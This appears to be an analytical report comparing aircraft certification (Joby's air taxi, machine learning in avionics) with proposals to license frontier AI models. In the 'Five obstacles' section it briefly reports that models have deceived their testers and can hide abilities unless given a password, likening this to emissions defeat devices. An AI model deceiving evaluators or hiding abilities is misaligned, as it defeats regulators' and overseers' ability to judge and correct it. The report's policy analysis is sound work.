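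The company had hoped to carry passengers before the end of 2026 under a government pilot programme. In November it postponed these flights to 2027, according to AVweb's *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*. It expects to train FAA pilots and make more flights of its own in the first half of 2027, before the FAA's main flight tests.

The change of route explains part of these eight years. The FAA took almost two years after its April 2022 decision to issue final criteria, and Joby had to plan around draft requirements in the meantime. But the slip from 2025 to 2027 happened after the criteria were final, while Joby was building and testing. Clear rules in 2018 would have saved Joby some time, but it would still have had to do that work.

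### Two levels of safety

In its 2022 proposal, the FAA set a single minimum for how well the aircraft should perform after a failure. Airbus, EASA, the US pilots' union and others asked for a higher target. The FAA responded by creating two approvals, called essential and increased performance. Joby's aircraft must qualify for at least one and can hold both, with different operating limits for each.

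| After a critical change of thrust | Essential performance | Increased performance |
|---|---|---|
| During take-off | Stop or land safely | Also able to continue the take-off and climb away |
| During landing | Complete the landing | Also able to abandon the landing safely |
| In flight | No need to reach the planned or an alternate landing site | Able to reach the planned or an alternate site |

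These resemble the two categories in SC-VTOL, Basic and Enhanced. The main difference is that EASA ties the category to the intended use, while the FAA, which declined to adopt SC-VTOL, approves a design separately from its operation. Under EASA's rules, an aircraft needs the Enhanced category to carry paying passengers or to fly over congested areas.

A manufacturer could therefore certify an air taxi in the United States with essential performance only, and the operating rules would determine where it may fly. The same aircraft could not carry paying passengers in Europe. A company that wants to sell in both markets has to design for the higher level from the beginning, with enough spare thrust and battery energy for the aircraft to continue flying after a failure. On a small electric aircraft, the extra weight is likely to reduce range or payload.

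For increased performance, the higher level, the FAA requires the aircraft to keep flying after any failure except those the applicant has shown to be extremely improbable. For many small aircraft, the FAA does not define "extremely improbable" by the figure it uses for airliners, so the strictness of this requirement depends on the figure it accepts for an air taxi.

The two sets of requirements differ even at the higher level. EASA defines several flight envelopes, or ranges of speed and manoeuvre, while the FAA uses one approved envelope and a minimum safe speed. Some commenters thought a minimum speed made sense only for an aircraft flying on its wings. The FAA disagreed and said its approach matched the level of safety in the existing rules for small airplanes and helicopters. The FAA also considered EASA's provision on vibration too narrow and wrote a broader one. For aircraft in the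 Enhanced category, EASA requires that no single structural failure be catastrophic. After comments, the FAA imposed a similar requirement on Joby's aircraft, whichever approval Joby seeks.

Applicants can also know more in advance with EASA than with the FAA, because EASA's means of compliance are public. As of 2024, the FAA had accepted no industry standards for powered-lift aircraft, so it agreed on Joby's means of compliance through issue papers, which competitors cannot read while the papers are open.

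### When supplements become a rulebook

Supporters of the small-airplane route were right that much of the baseline still applied. The FAA kept many sections of the rules for small airplanes, engines and propellers unchanged in Joby's criteria, including the main requirement for system safety assessments. But it wrote new text to replace the sections on flight, propulsion and control, which are the core of an aircraft. It also had to redefine terms in the sections it kept, specifying that "airplane" and "rotorcraft" in the engine and propeller rules now meant "aircraft", and that "this part" meant the Joby criteria. A regulator that redefines the basic terms of its rules is writing a new code rather than supplementing the existing one.

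The test of equivalent safety also constrains the FAA much less when the whole aircraft is new. The FAA could compare the 787's battery with the level of safety it already required of airliner batteries, but it first had to choose a comparison for an air taxi because neither airplanes nor helicopters were an exact match. The argument over essential and increased performance was about how safe a new form of transport should be. Authorities normally settle such questions in a general rule, but the FAA settled this one in a document about one company's aircraft.

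The FAA did so openly, and 46 organisations and individuals commented. Among them were Archer, Lilium and other rivals of Joby, presumably because they expected the FAA to reuse the text. Eleven weeks later, the Federal Register (2024) published another set of special-class criteria that repeated some of the same passages.

EASA's method is better suited to a class of aircraft that many companies want to build, because the agency can settle common questions once and every applicant can see the result. The FAA's method lets it fit the requirements more closely to each aircraft. After receiving comments, the FAA removed requirements for aerobatics, operations on water and flight in known icing because Joby had not asked for those approvals. It can add icing requirements if Joby applies for that approval later. The drawback is that FAA staff must repeat much of the work for each model. A few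 people GAO interviewed thought this might become too time-consuming if manufacturers try to certify many different designs.

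## Machine learning inside aircraft: how aviation handles AI itself

An electric air taxi is an unfamiliar aircraft, but its engineers decided what each part should do, and the FAA can check each part against that intention. With machine learning, engineers supply examples, and a training program adjusts a model to reproduce them. Aviation authorities accept that they need new methods to check these models, and they are developing those methods first for components whose failure would do limited harm.

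### Why a trained network does not fit the software rules

Developers of aircraft software usually follow a standard called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. They write down what the software must do, break this into more detailed requirements, and link each piece of code to one of them. For example, if a warning must sound when the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its landing gear up, an engineer can point to the line of code that compares the altitude with 500 feet and to the test that checks it. Engineers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests run. If no test reaches a line, either the tests are incomplete or the line does something the requirements don't call for.

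A neural network is a long series of simple calculations that multiply numbers by weights and add up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the examples. If engineers trained a network to give the landing-gear warning, they would probably not find the figure of 500 feet anywhere in it. Measuring coverage would not help either. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) points out that every part of a network is active to some degree for every input, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage without showing that the network works.

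According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, conventional methods still apply to the hardware and software that run a neural network. Engineers can trace these to the network's definition, but they cannot trace the network's weights to higher-level requirements. They also struggle to analyse how each component might fail and what would result, because they may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance.

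### The FAA's step-by-step policy

In its roadmap, the FAA distinguishes between "learned" AI, which does not change in service, and "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. A manufacturer may retrain a learned system on data collected in flight, but it must show that each new version is safe. It cannot do this for a learning system, which has no fixed version to examine. The FAA suggests that learning systems may need new regulations, perhaps with continuous monitoring or repeated certification. It has given them low priority and expected them to remain a research subject for more than three years.

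The FAA expects its existing rules to be adequate for learned AI. They require a system to perform its intended function and its designer to reduce the risk from failures to an acceptable level, but they do not specify how to build the system. The FAA applied the same rules when aircraft first used software. However, it lacks an accepted means of compliance for neural networks.

To find a way to assure learned systems, the FAA encourages companies to begin with less critical functions, small drones and experimental aircraft, and to move up as they gain experience. Aviation gives each function a design assurance level according to the harm its failure could do, from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). In 2024 the FAA thought that internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

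The roadmap is less clear about special conditions. The FAA writes that project-specific issue papers will lead to special conditions, which will record the criteria for later projects. But it also expects the existing rules to be adequate, and it can write special conditions only when they are not.

The FAA planned to draft a policy statement by the end of 2024 asking applicants to tell the agency early about any use of AI. It intended to follow this with position papers on particular uses in early 2026, but gave no date for general guidance. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes FAA and EASA guidance as still in development. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US research report published in June 2026, notes that it is still unclear how to certify such systems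 with confidence.

### A network that recommends an altitude

Collins Aerospace, a large American avionics manufacturer, gave the FAA one of its first machine learning cases. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude to fly at. Collins replaced the function's algorithm, which needed a lot of computing power, with a small neural network. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so the function is at level D. Collins engineer Kyle Ford said the company had worked directly with the FAA for more than a year, according to *Certifying the Future*, a report on an industry panel (Evans, 2025). The aim was to test the certification process with a function that offered pilots nothing new.

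Collins began with a white paper that described the network's design and its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the network is meant to work. The paper explained where the training data came from, how Collins selected them, and which tools and settings it used in training. It also gave test results for accuracy, reliability and the function's other requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could show compliance, and the FAA recorded the agreement in approved issue paper SP06883WI-Q. The agreement can be used for several of the FAA's equipment standards, so it may apply to more than one product.

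This account comes from Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom, Darren Cofer, works for Collins. They list the types of evidence but not the accuracy the FAA required or how many tests Collins ran. They say the network had to meet the usual level of assurance even though it was only one part of a larger piece of software. They also urge the authorities to publish more detailed issue papers and certification review items for common uses of AI, so that other applicants know what to expect.

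The FAA has described six characteristics for which it expects applicants to set requirements and supply evidence. The right-hand column illustrates what each might mean for a cruise-altitude network. These examples are not the terms agreed with Collins.

| Characteristic | Possible question about a cruise-altitude network |
|---|---|
| Precision | How close is its answer to the correct altitude in the data? |
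| Behaviour | What does it recommend inside and outside its operating range? |
| Expected error | How large will its errors be on new flights? |
| Level of confidence | How certain are the engineers of that estimate? |
| Sensitivity | Does a small change in temperature cause a large change in the answer? |
| Data completeness | Do the data cover every valid combination of weight, wind and temperature? |

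The Collins network replaced an existing algorithm, so engineers could presumably use that algorithm to generate as many correct answers as they needed and compare the network's output with them. Many developers will not have this advantage. For example, no such algorithm exists for detecting obstacles on a runway, so people have to label the images or collect other evidence of what was there.

### Learning assurance in Europe

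The FAA works upwards from individual projects, while EASA began with general guidance. EASA published a roadmap in 2020 and a concept paper in 2021, and extended the paper in March 2024. EASA divides AI applications into three levels: assistance to humans (level 1), teamwork between humans and AI (level 2), and advanced automation (level 3). These levels describe how much control people keep and are separate from the assurance levels A to E, which describe how much harm a failure could do.

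Engineers cannot trace a neural network's individual weights to requirements, so EASA asks for evidence about the data and the training. It calls this process learning assurance. The applicant defines the operating conditions, collects data that cover them, and divides the data into sets for training, for adjusting the model and for the final test. It also keeps records that let an auditor reconstruct how each version was produced. After training, the applicant measures performance on the independent test data, including how the network reacts to noise and unusual conditions. It must also put a numerical limit on how much worse the network may perform on new data.

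The applicant then freezes the network, transfers it to the aircraft's computer, and shows that the transfer has not degraded it. Training usually takes place on much more powerful machines, and small numerical differences between the two can matter. Engineers must be able to investigate the network's behaviour, and pilots must get explanations in time to use them. Where an explanation is incomplete, EASA expects other safety measures to cover the remaining risk.

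EASA initially accepts only networks trained in advance on labelled examples, and accepts none at assurance levels A or B. It has nevertheless used special conditions and certification review items for early applications, basing them on the concept paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals by the end of 2025. CAPA's news brief *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reported that EASA was updating special conditions for AI on large airplanes and might, in early 2026, certify a system that detects other aircraft.

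In November 2025 EASA published its first proposal for general rules, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). As of September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to comments on the first proposal or issued the second, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). However, a concept paper from June 2026 extends the guidance to level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024) had estimated the end of 2025 for the level 3 guidance and the end of 2027 for the rulemaking.

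EASA is therefore writing general rules for AI much earlier than the authorities did for fly-by-wire controls. As with air taxis, applicants can see in advance what EASA will expect, but the agency has less experience from real projects to draw on than the FAA's method should produce.

### A standard for less critical systems

Both authorities hope to use a common industry standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, formed a joint committee for AI in 2019. The standard adds a development process for the trained model between the existing standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware. Engineers first specify, train and verify the model. They then install it and verify it again as part of the system, because nobody can confirm from the software alone that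 the installed model still behaves like the trained one.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the limits of the standard's first edition. The edition covers only models that are trained on labelled examples and do not change in service, and only for functions up to assurance level C. Applicants cannot use it for a function that a safety assessment puts at level A or B. It also leaves out human factors and information security, although attackers are a concern for a system that depends on its data.

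The committee hoped to have a means of compliance by autumn 2022. A ballot on the draft, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee moved its target to June 2026. In June 2026, EUROCAE's annual report (2026) still listed the standard as under development. A companion report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, according to EUROCAE.

EASA mainly wants the draft finished in time for its own rules, while the FAA thinks it concentrates too much on the development process and not enough on the finished model. A careful process can still produce a bad model, and tests of the finished model can miss the conditions in which it fails.

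### What testing can establish

If a network fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95 per cent upper bound on p, engineers ask how high the failure rate could be if such a clean run still had a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 trials with no failures, they can therefore claim a failure rate below about one in 1,000. The table shows what lower rates require. The last column assumes that each flight hour is one trial and that 1,000 aircraft fly day and night.

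| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials if one fails | Time for 1,000 aircraft, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 125 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | About 340 years |

A developer could probably run three million trials in a simulator, but three billion would be much harder. If the developer found a failure and retrained the network to correct it, the trials would, strictly speaking, have to start again from zero for the new version.

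The formula is valid only if the trials represent the conditions of real flights, which is harder to ensure than running enough of them. Suppose that low sun on a wet runway occurs on one flight in 10,000 and the network fails half the time in those conditions, so that it fails on at least one flight in 20,000. If the developer's tests leave out those conditions, three million trials without a failure will suggest a failure rate below one in a million, which is too low by a factor of at least 50. More trials of the same kind would lower the estimate without making it more accurate. Boeing's failure estimate for the 787 battery, based on industrial cells, had the same weakness.

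The trials must also be independent. Three million video frames at 30 frames a second amount to less than 28 hours of flying, and consecutive frames are almost identical. One panellist in Evans said his former company had flown more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train a system that detects other traffic. Even if the company had saved all of them for testing and the system had made no mistakes, the company could have claimed only that the failure rate was below about one in 5,700. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby told the same panel that developers must prove their training data cover the weather, lighting and geometry of the aircraft's operations. He called this hard but manageable.

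For some networks, mathematical proof can provide guarantees that testing cannot. Julian (2019), *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, calculated bounds on a network's outputs and used them to find every way an encounter between two aircraft could end. The method showed that networks modelled on a real collision-avoidance system were safe as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within assumed limits. Relaxing those limits made some encounters potentially unsafe. Cofer (2023) described a similar analysis of a Boeing network. It confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from another one flying dangerously close in the same direction, but found that it failed to turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

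Designers can also limit the effects of a failure. Durand said Joby's automation uses machine learning only for navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Other layers of hardware and software detect a fault, alert the pilot and switch to a safe mode. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and a monitor misses one in 10,000 of these errors. Together they fail once in 100 million hours, yet engineers can check each figure with about 30,000 trials. But if fog makes both fail, the two rates can't be multiplied. The FAA also asks why a backup system that can guarantee safety shouldn't be used all the time.

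### Examining AI like a pilot

In Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety* in 2020, Mark Roboff, then chairman of SAE's AI committee, argued that authorities could certify neural networks much as they license pilots, without waiting for researchers to explain the networks' inner workings. Examiners rely on a pilot's training and on a check ride, a practical test in flight, rather than studying the neurons in the pilot's brain. For a neural network, deciding whether training data represent the real world would be like approving a ground school, and setting requirements for simulators and tests would be like designing a check ride. Trust could also grow in stages, as it does for pilots, who fly with an instructor before they fly alone and usually spend years as a co-pilot before they command an airliner.

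In its roadmap, the FAA tells staff and industry to treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human. The agency worries that calling AI a "copilot" would blur responsibility, which it believes should remain with the designer. It also warns that an automated system fails differently from a person, so a pilot who expects it to behave like a human may misunderstand a failure. An FAA advisory subcommittee thought the principle of treating AI as a computer needed clarification, since AI can produce new solutions to some problems and might one day be able to reason or negotiate with pilots.

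A check ride also depends on what examiners already know about people. It lasts only a few hours and covers a handful of situations, but an examiner can assume that a candidate who recognises a runway at noon will recognise it at dusk. Nobody can safely assume this about a neural network. An unnoticed fault in a network also affects every aircraft that carries it, not just one pilot's flights.

These objections are stronger against a short examination than against judging AI by its behaviour. Ford said Collins verifies a function by what it does and how it affects the safety of the system, whether or not it contains a neural network. The FAA hopes for an industry standard on testing some learned systems without looking inside them, and its policy is to extend trust in stages, starting with minor functions. Pilots' examinations are therefore a reasonable model for how authorities might extend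 permission to AI, but a poor guide to how much testing AI needs.

### From one function to a general-purpose model

These methods depend on knowing what a component is for. Collins's network receives a fixed set of inputs and recommends an altitude. It is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. Engineers can define the conditions in which it will operate, work out the harm a wrong answer could do, and set an assurance level. The AIA, a trade association for American aerospace manufacturers, wants regulators to judge AI by its role in the aircraft instead of regulating the model itself, which makes sense when that role is known.

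A general-purpose model accepts almost any text, and often images and other data. Its users decide what to do with it. One may use it to correct a student's essay and another to look for weaknesses in a bank's software, and no single assurance level fits both uses. A developer can freeze the weights, which would make the model "learned" in the FAA's sense, but its behaviour will still vary with its instructions, the documents it is given and the tools it can operate. Many models also generate text partly at random, so a repeated question may get a different answer.

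The 3/n calculation is especially difficult to apply to such a model. Engineers can estimate how often an aircraft will meet fog, but not what millions of users will ask. Some users will also search for the rare request that makes the model fail. Mathematical proof is limited too, because nobody has a formula for harmful advice comparable to the condition on speeds and angles that defines "turn away from the other aircraft". The developer may also have no pilot or independent backup system to catch a mistake, since it does not control everything its customers connect to the model.

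## Proposals to certify frontier models as aircraft are certified

Aviation authorities can approve a small neural network because they know what it is for. Several people have nevertheless proposed that governments certify general-purpose models, often citing the FAA as an example. The most detailed plan is *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the FAA's type certification order, including most of its documents, to AI.

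### A type certificate for a model

Under the plan, a hypothetical agency called the Federal AI Administration would certify models. A company would need the agency's permission to train a very large model, and again to release it. The certificate would cover the model, not the products that customers build on it. The plan divides each project into five phases that match how developers already work.

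| Phase | What the developer does | What the agency decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Plans the model and discusses it informally with the agency | Whether the planned computing power brings the model under the procedure |
| Before training | Describes the model, its expected abilities, the safety measures and the security of the data centres | Whether to authorise training |
| Training | Trains the model, tests intermediate versions and plans the final tests | Whether to accept the certification basis, the test plan and the finished model |
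| Showing compliance | Runs the tests and argues that the model meets each requirement | Whether to allow release, and on what terms |
| After release | Repeats tests, reports incidents and admits inspectors | Whether to suspend or revoke the certificate |

The procedure applies to models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or individual calculations. This threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. When the plan appeared in August 2024, no known model had reached the threshold. The agency could also apply the procedure to a model below the threshold if it had a new architecture or its developer expected it to have new abilities.

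Before training a model, the developer must predict how well it will perform at several checkpoints, which are intermediate versions saved during training. The developer can estimate overall performance from computing power and data, but particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. It has to pay for unnecessary safeguards if it predicts too much and may face a pause if it predicts too little. A board of officials and independent experts can stop training if the model matches the best in existence a third of the way through and the developer expects it to improve much further.

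After training, the agency gets full access to the model and repeats a sample of the developer's tests, preferably without revealing which ones. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can change it, but then has to repeat many of the tests. The developer can also ask the agency to approve a more limited use to which the requirement does not apply.

### Special conditions written during training

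The FAA and an aircraft manufacturer agree on the certification basis early in the project. Under the AI plan, the agency and the developer write it together during the months of training, with the agency mainly responsible for the requirements and the developer for the test plan. This saves time and partly solves another problem, which is that a developer cannot describe an ability before the model has it. Checkpoints provide evidence of the model's abilities while the two sides are still writing.

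Most requirements would come from a general federal code on harms ranging from bias to catastrophe, and special conditions would cover whatever the code left out. As a precedent, *Certified Safe* cites the Airbus A380, whose certification basis included 32 special conditions on subjects such as the stairways between its two decks. The paper's AI example is a model that turns out during training to be able to use the internet unaided. The agency might then require the model to obey robots.txt files, in which website owners list the pages that automated programs may visit, and somebody would have to design a new test of whether it does.

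Under American aviation law, the FAA can write a special condition only when an aircraft has a novel or unusual design feature. A model that has learned to browse the web may have the same design as its predecessor and only more training, so an AI agency that wrote a special condition for it would be responding to what the model can do. The disclosure law that Congress passed after the 737 MAX crashes also depends on what a system does, regardless of what its maker calls it.

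The A380's 32 special conditions supplemented thousands of general requirements, many of them very precise. For example, a two-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent at a certain stage of take-off. No such code exists for AI, and the plan does not supply one. A regulator that started today would have to write almost every requirement from scratch, as the FAA did for the core of Joby's air taxi. It would also have no established level of safety for judging whether a special condition was too strict or too lenient. The plan recommends starting with broad principles and making them more specific as the agency gains experience, much as EASA published objectives for air taxis before it had settled the means of compliance.

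### Five obstacles

The plan rates twelve difficulties and calls five of them "deep", meaning that approval cannot work without much more research.

One of the five difficulties is writing a complete list of requirements. The usual method is to list the ways harm could occur and write a requirement to address each. For instance, aviation rules require that a flight attendant be able to enter the cockpit in case both pilots become incapacitated. Regulators have little experience of serious harm from AI to draw on, and they may wrongly assume that future harms will resemble past ones. Several weaknesses that are tolerable separately may also combine into a failure that no requirement covers. A special condition can add a requirement only for a danger that somebody has noticed.

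Another major obstacle is finding tests that show whether a model meets each requirement. The FAA's rules for commercial space launches limit the expected number of casualties from certain hazards to 0.0001. Nobody can reliably calculate such a figure for most AI risks. In some experiments, models have deceived the people testing them, and researchers have shown that a model can hide an ability unless it receives a password. A company could hide abilities this way to pass a test, much as Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. Regulators learned about those devices when an employee disobeyed his supervisors.

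The US congressman Sam Liccardo argues in *AI doesn't need a regulator, it needs a referee* that traditional regulation will not contain AI's risks, because developers cannot predict or explain everything their models do and criminals can get around the safeguards. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone. But Boeing made the 787's battery safer by enclosing it in steel, without knowing why its cells had failed. A regulator could similarly limit what a model can access and require the developer to monitor its use, although a capable model may be harder to contain than a burning battery.

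The plan's third fundamental obstacle is that a developer could secretly put a trained model to work for its own engineers before the agency approves it. The plan relies on whistleblower protections and technical checks of the hardware, but does not claim that these are sufficient.

The computing threshold also becomes less useful over time. The plan cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, and that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. In 2024 a model at the threshold cost roughly $150 million to train. If both trends continue, the cost of an equally capable model after t years is:

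$150 million × 2^(−1.5t) × 2^(−0.5t) = $150 million ÷ 4^t

After four years that is about $600,000, reasonably close to the forecast of $1 million by 2028 quoted in the plan. The model would also need only 1/64 of the operations, or about 1.6 × 10²⁴, so it would fall below the threshold for the agency's oversight. If the agency lowered the threshold to cover such models, it would have to oversee many more companies. The plan suggests several thresholds, with lighter duties at the lower ones.

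The remaining obstacle is delay. The plan assumes that no developer's lead lasts longer than a year, and it raises the concern that a slow procedure would lose the United States its advantage over China. Standard tests and guidance are meant to speed up reviews, as they did for medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But even an 11-month review would take up almost all of a one-year lead.

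### What has changed since 2024

The plan assumes that each developer releases a new generation of models every one to two years, so the agency would handle only a few projects at once. By 2026, developers were releasing frontier models every few months. If five companies each apply every 18 months and a review takes six months, the agency receives 3.3 applications a year and works on fewer than two at a time. If they apply every three months, it receives 20 a year and works on ten at a time.

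Staffing would be a problem for an agency that certified frontier models as the FAA certifies aircraft. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts, while only about 5 per cent of people with doctorates in AI work in government. The AI agency could reduce its workload by treating most new models as minor changes to certified ones, but developers would then have a reason to play down what was new, as Boeing did with MCAS.

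The plan's evidence for the FAA's success is also out of date. The plan says that American commercial aviation had suffered only two deaths since 2010, but in January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Even before that collision, the figure was a poor measure of certification. It reflects the work of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers as well as the quality of designs, and it leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in 737 MAX aircraft, which the FAA had certified.

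### Why approval may not suit AI

A regulator can approve a product on the basis of experiments only if the product is well defined and experiments can measure its harms. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that frontier AI meets either condition. Daniel Carpenter has written extensively about the FDA, which approves a drug after trials on thousands of patients. Carpenter and Ezell identify four areas in which approval fits AI badly. Special conditions would help with some of these more than others.

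Special conditions would help most with uncertainty about the harms. A drug trial can show how often a known side effect occurs, but it cannot give the odds of a harm that nobody has imagined. With special conditions, a regulator does not need to foresee every danger when it writes the general rules, because it can add a requirement when evidence of a new danger appears. For AI, the European version of this power would be more useful than the American one, because EASA can also act on experience with similar products or on a newly identified hazard. The regulator would still need a test of whether the model met the new requirement.

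Special conditions could also help, up to a point, where responsibility is divided among several companies. One company may train a model, another adapt it, and a third connect it to a bank's computers. Airlines had to provide part of the protection for the Boeing 787's network by running their own security programmes. A condition on an AI model could similarly require the developer to supply it only to customers who accept certain duties. This would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download.

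The other two areas are defining the product and dealing with risks that can spread. A special condition applies to a particular product, so it is little help when the product keeps changing. A customer can alter a model's behaviour with further training or give it new tools, and the regulator must then decide whether it is still the certified model. A condition on release also does little about risks that spread. If thieves copy a model during training, they can use it anywhere, regardless of the certificate's terms. This is why *Certified Safe* requires approval of the data centre's security before training begins.

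Carpenter and Ezell think that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems with approval. They also think that AI developers, like drug companies, may have good reason not to antagonise their regulator. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they depend on the agency's next approval, and frontier models go out of date even faster than drugs. An aircraft manufacturer depends less on its next approval because it can sell the same design for decades.

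### Who would write the missing requirement?

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called for a regulator modelled on agencies such as the FAA that could block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. Of the proposals that leaders of AI companies were making by then, his was the closest to aviation. Anthropic had previously supported only laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless work and missed the real risks. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that a model could seriously threaten computer security.

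According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the accompanying framework would have qualified outside organisations test models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The framework also refers to licences for the testing organisations.

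The four areas would serve as general rules, but a model might develop a dangerous ability outside all of them, perhaps a new way of manipulating financial markets without breaking into any computer. Under this framework, someone would need authority to add a fifth area or write a requirement for that one model. Amodei's reason for waiting until 2026 was that legislators cannot foresee the form of a new danger, and this also applies to dangers that come after the four he lists.

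OpenAI published its own framework eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's framework, found that it described the pre-emption of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess models, most of which policymakers would have to supply. *Certified Safe* instead recommends working on tests and conditions for release before creating any approval system.

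The National reported that Amodei published another essay on 30 November 2026 calling on Congress to pass legislation with five elements. The legislation would require developers to assess the risks of their models and submit to testing and auditing, and it would give independent auditors the same kind of access as employees. It would also limit how fast AI models improve themselves and regulate the pace of frontier development.

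Auditors with such access might notice an unforeseen ability in a model before an outside regulator did. The FAA's certification engineers did not know how powerful MCAS had become, though people inside Boeing did. But an auditor who finds something that no rule covers can only report it, unless the law lets someone turn the finding into a requirement.

Amodei also wanted Congress to stop developers from using a frontier model to train its successors for 60 to 90 days, so that researchers could test it and improve security. This would address some of the internal use that *Certified Safe* found hard to control. It might also give a regulator a little time to write a special condition, but EASA took almost nine months to turn its draft special condition for air taxis into a final text, and the FAA took 16 months to do the same with Joby's criteria. Less than two weeks after its shares began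 trading on the Nasdaq, Anthropic voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the industry. Aviation has long used such bodies, including RTCA and SAE International, to write detailed technical standards. Their members know the technology but can take years to agree, and the joint committee on machine learning in aircraft is years behind schedule. These bodies mostly supply means of compliance, while the aviation authority decides what the aircraft must achieve. If an AI standards body did both, the companies paying for it would have a say in whether a new danger needed a requirement.

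The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the US House of Representatives, relies on licensed assessors. They resemble the people inside aircraft manufacturers who make findings for the FAA. The FAA lets those people judge whether a design meets a requirement but writes every special condition itself. A similar division would make sense for AI, because an assessor who could invent requirements would have great power over a developer, and two assessors might treat the same ability differently. Assessors would then need a public official to whom they could refer anything the existing requirements did not cover.

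A framework from November 2026 proposes a common scale for AI hazards. Aviation already has such a scale in its levels of severity. A common scale could be useful when a new ability appears, because people can agree that its effects would be catastrophic without first agreeing on whether it is novel or which rule covers it. EASA's criticality criterion has the same advantage. But aviation's scale also sets a tolerable probability for each level. An AI regulator could say how bad an outcome would be but would usually have no reliable estimate of its probability.

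### Capture, power and the case for a ban

Regulatory capture occurs when companies gain so much influence over their regulator that it serves their interests instead of the public's. Critics of licensing fear that large AI developers would use it to keep out smaller rivals. Even without lobbying, companies with many earlier approvals are likely to get faster decisions and need less evidence. *Certified Safe* treats the burden on small companies as easy to solve, because few of them could afford to train a frontier model and the government could subsidise those that did. Capture is harder to dismiss for special conditions, because the regulator negotiates them with a single company that knows far more about the product than it does.

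OpenAI and Anthropic are also proposing rules for themselves, and Anthropic intends to spend substantial sums promoting its proposal. Some of Anthropic's terms, however, don't suit a company looking for protection. According to Quartz (2026), fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations, and state rules would remain in force unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous. Anthropic (2026) also says that compliance with federal rules should not by itself protect a company from liability under state law. Large companies could still afford testing more easily than small ones. Regulators could guard against capture by publishing each draft condition for comment, as the FAA did with Joby's criteria, so that competitors and the public could object to favourable treatment.

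Other critics worry more about the regulator. Under the *Certified Safe* plan, the regulator would have full access to the most capable models, could halt their training and could write rules for a single company. A government might use these powers to punish a developer that had displeased it or to obtain a model for its own purposes. Amodei, who shares part of this concern, doubts that either governments or companies can safely have complete control of very powerful AI, and proposes that anyone facing action by a government agency should have access to AI at least as capable as the agency's. The limits on special conditions in aviation would be useful here too. An AI regulator could easily explain what is novel and why the existing rules are inadequate, but it could not limit itself to requiring an equivalent level of safety, because there is no general standard yet.

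Other critics, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, want an international agreement to stop the development of AI much more capable than humans, which they believe would probably kill everyone. They argue that a certificate would give false assurance, since nobody knows how to make such a system safe and the first serious failure could end humanity. Aviation regulators improved their rules after accidents that killed hundreds of people at a time, but AI regulators might not get the chance to learn from failures. Amodei himself defends the comparison with aircraft only for the current stage of AI.

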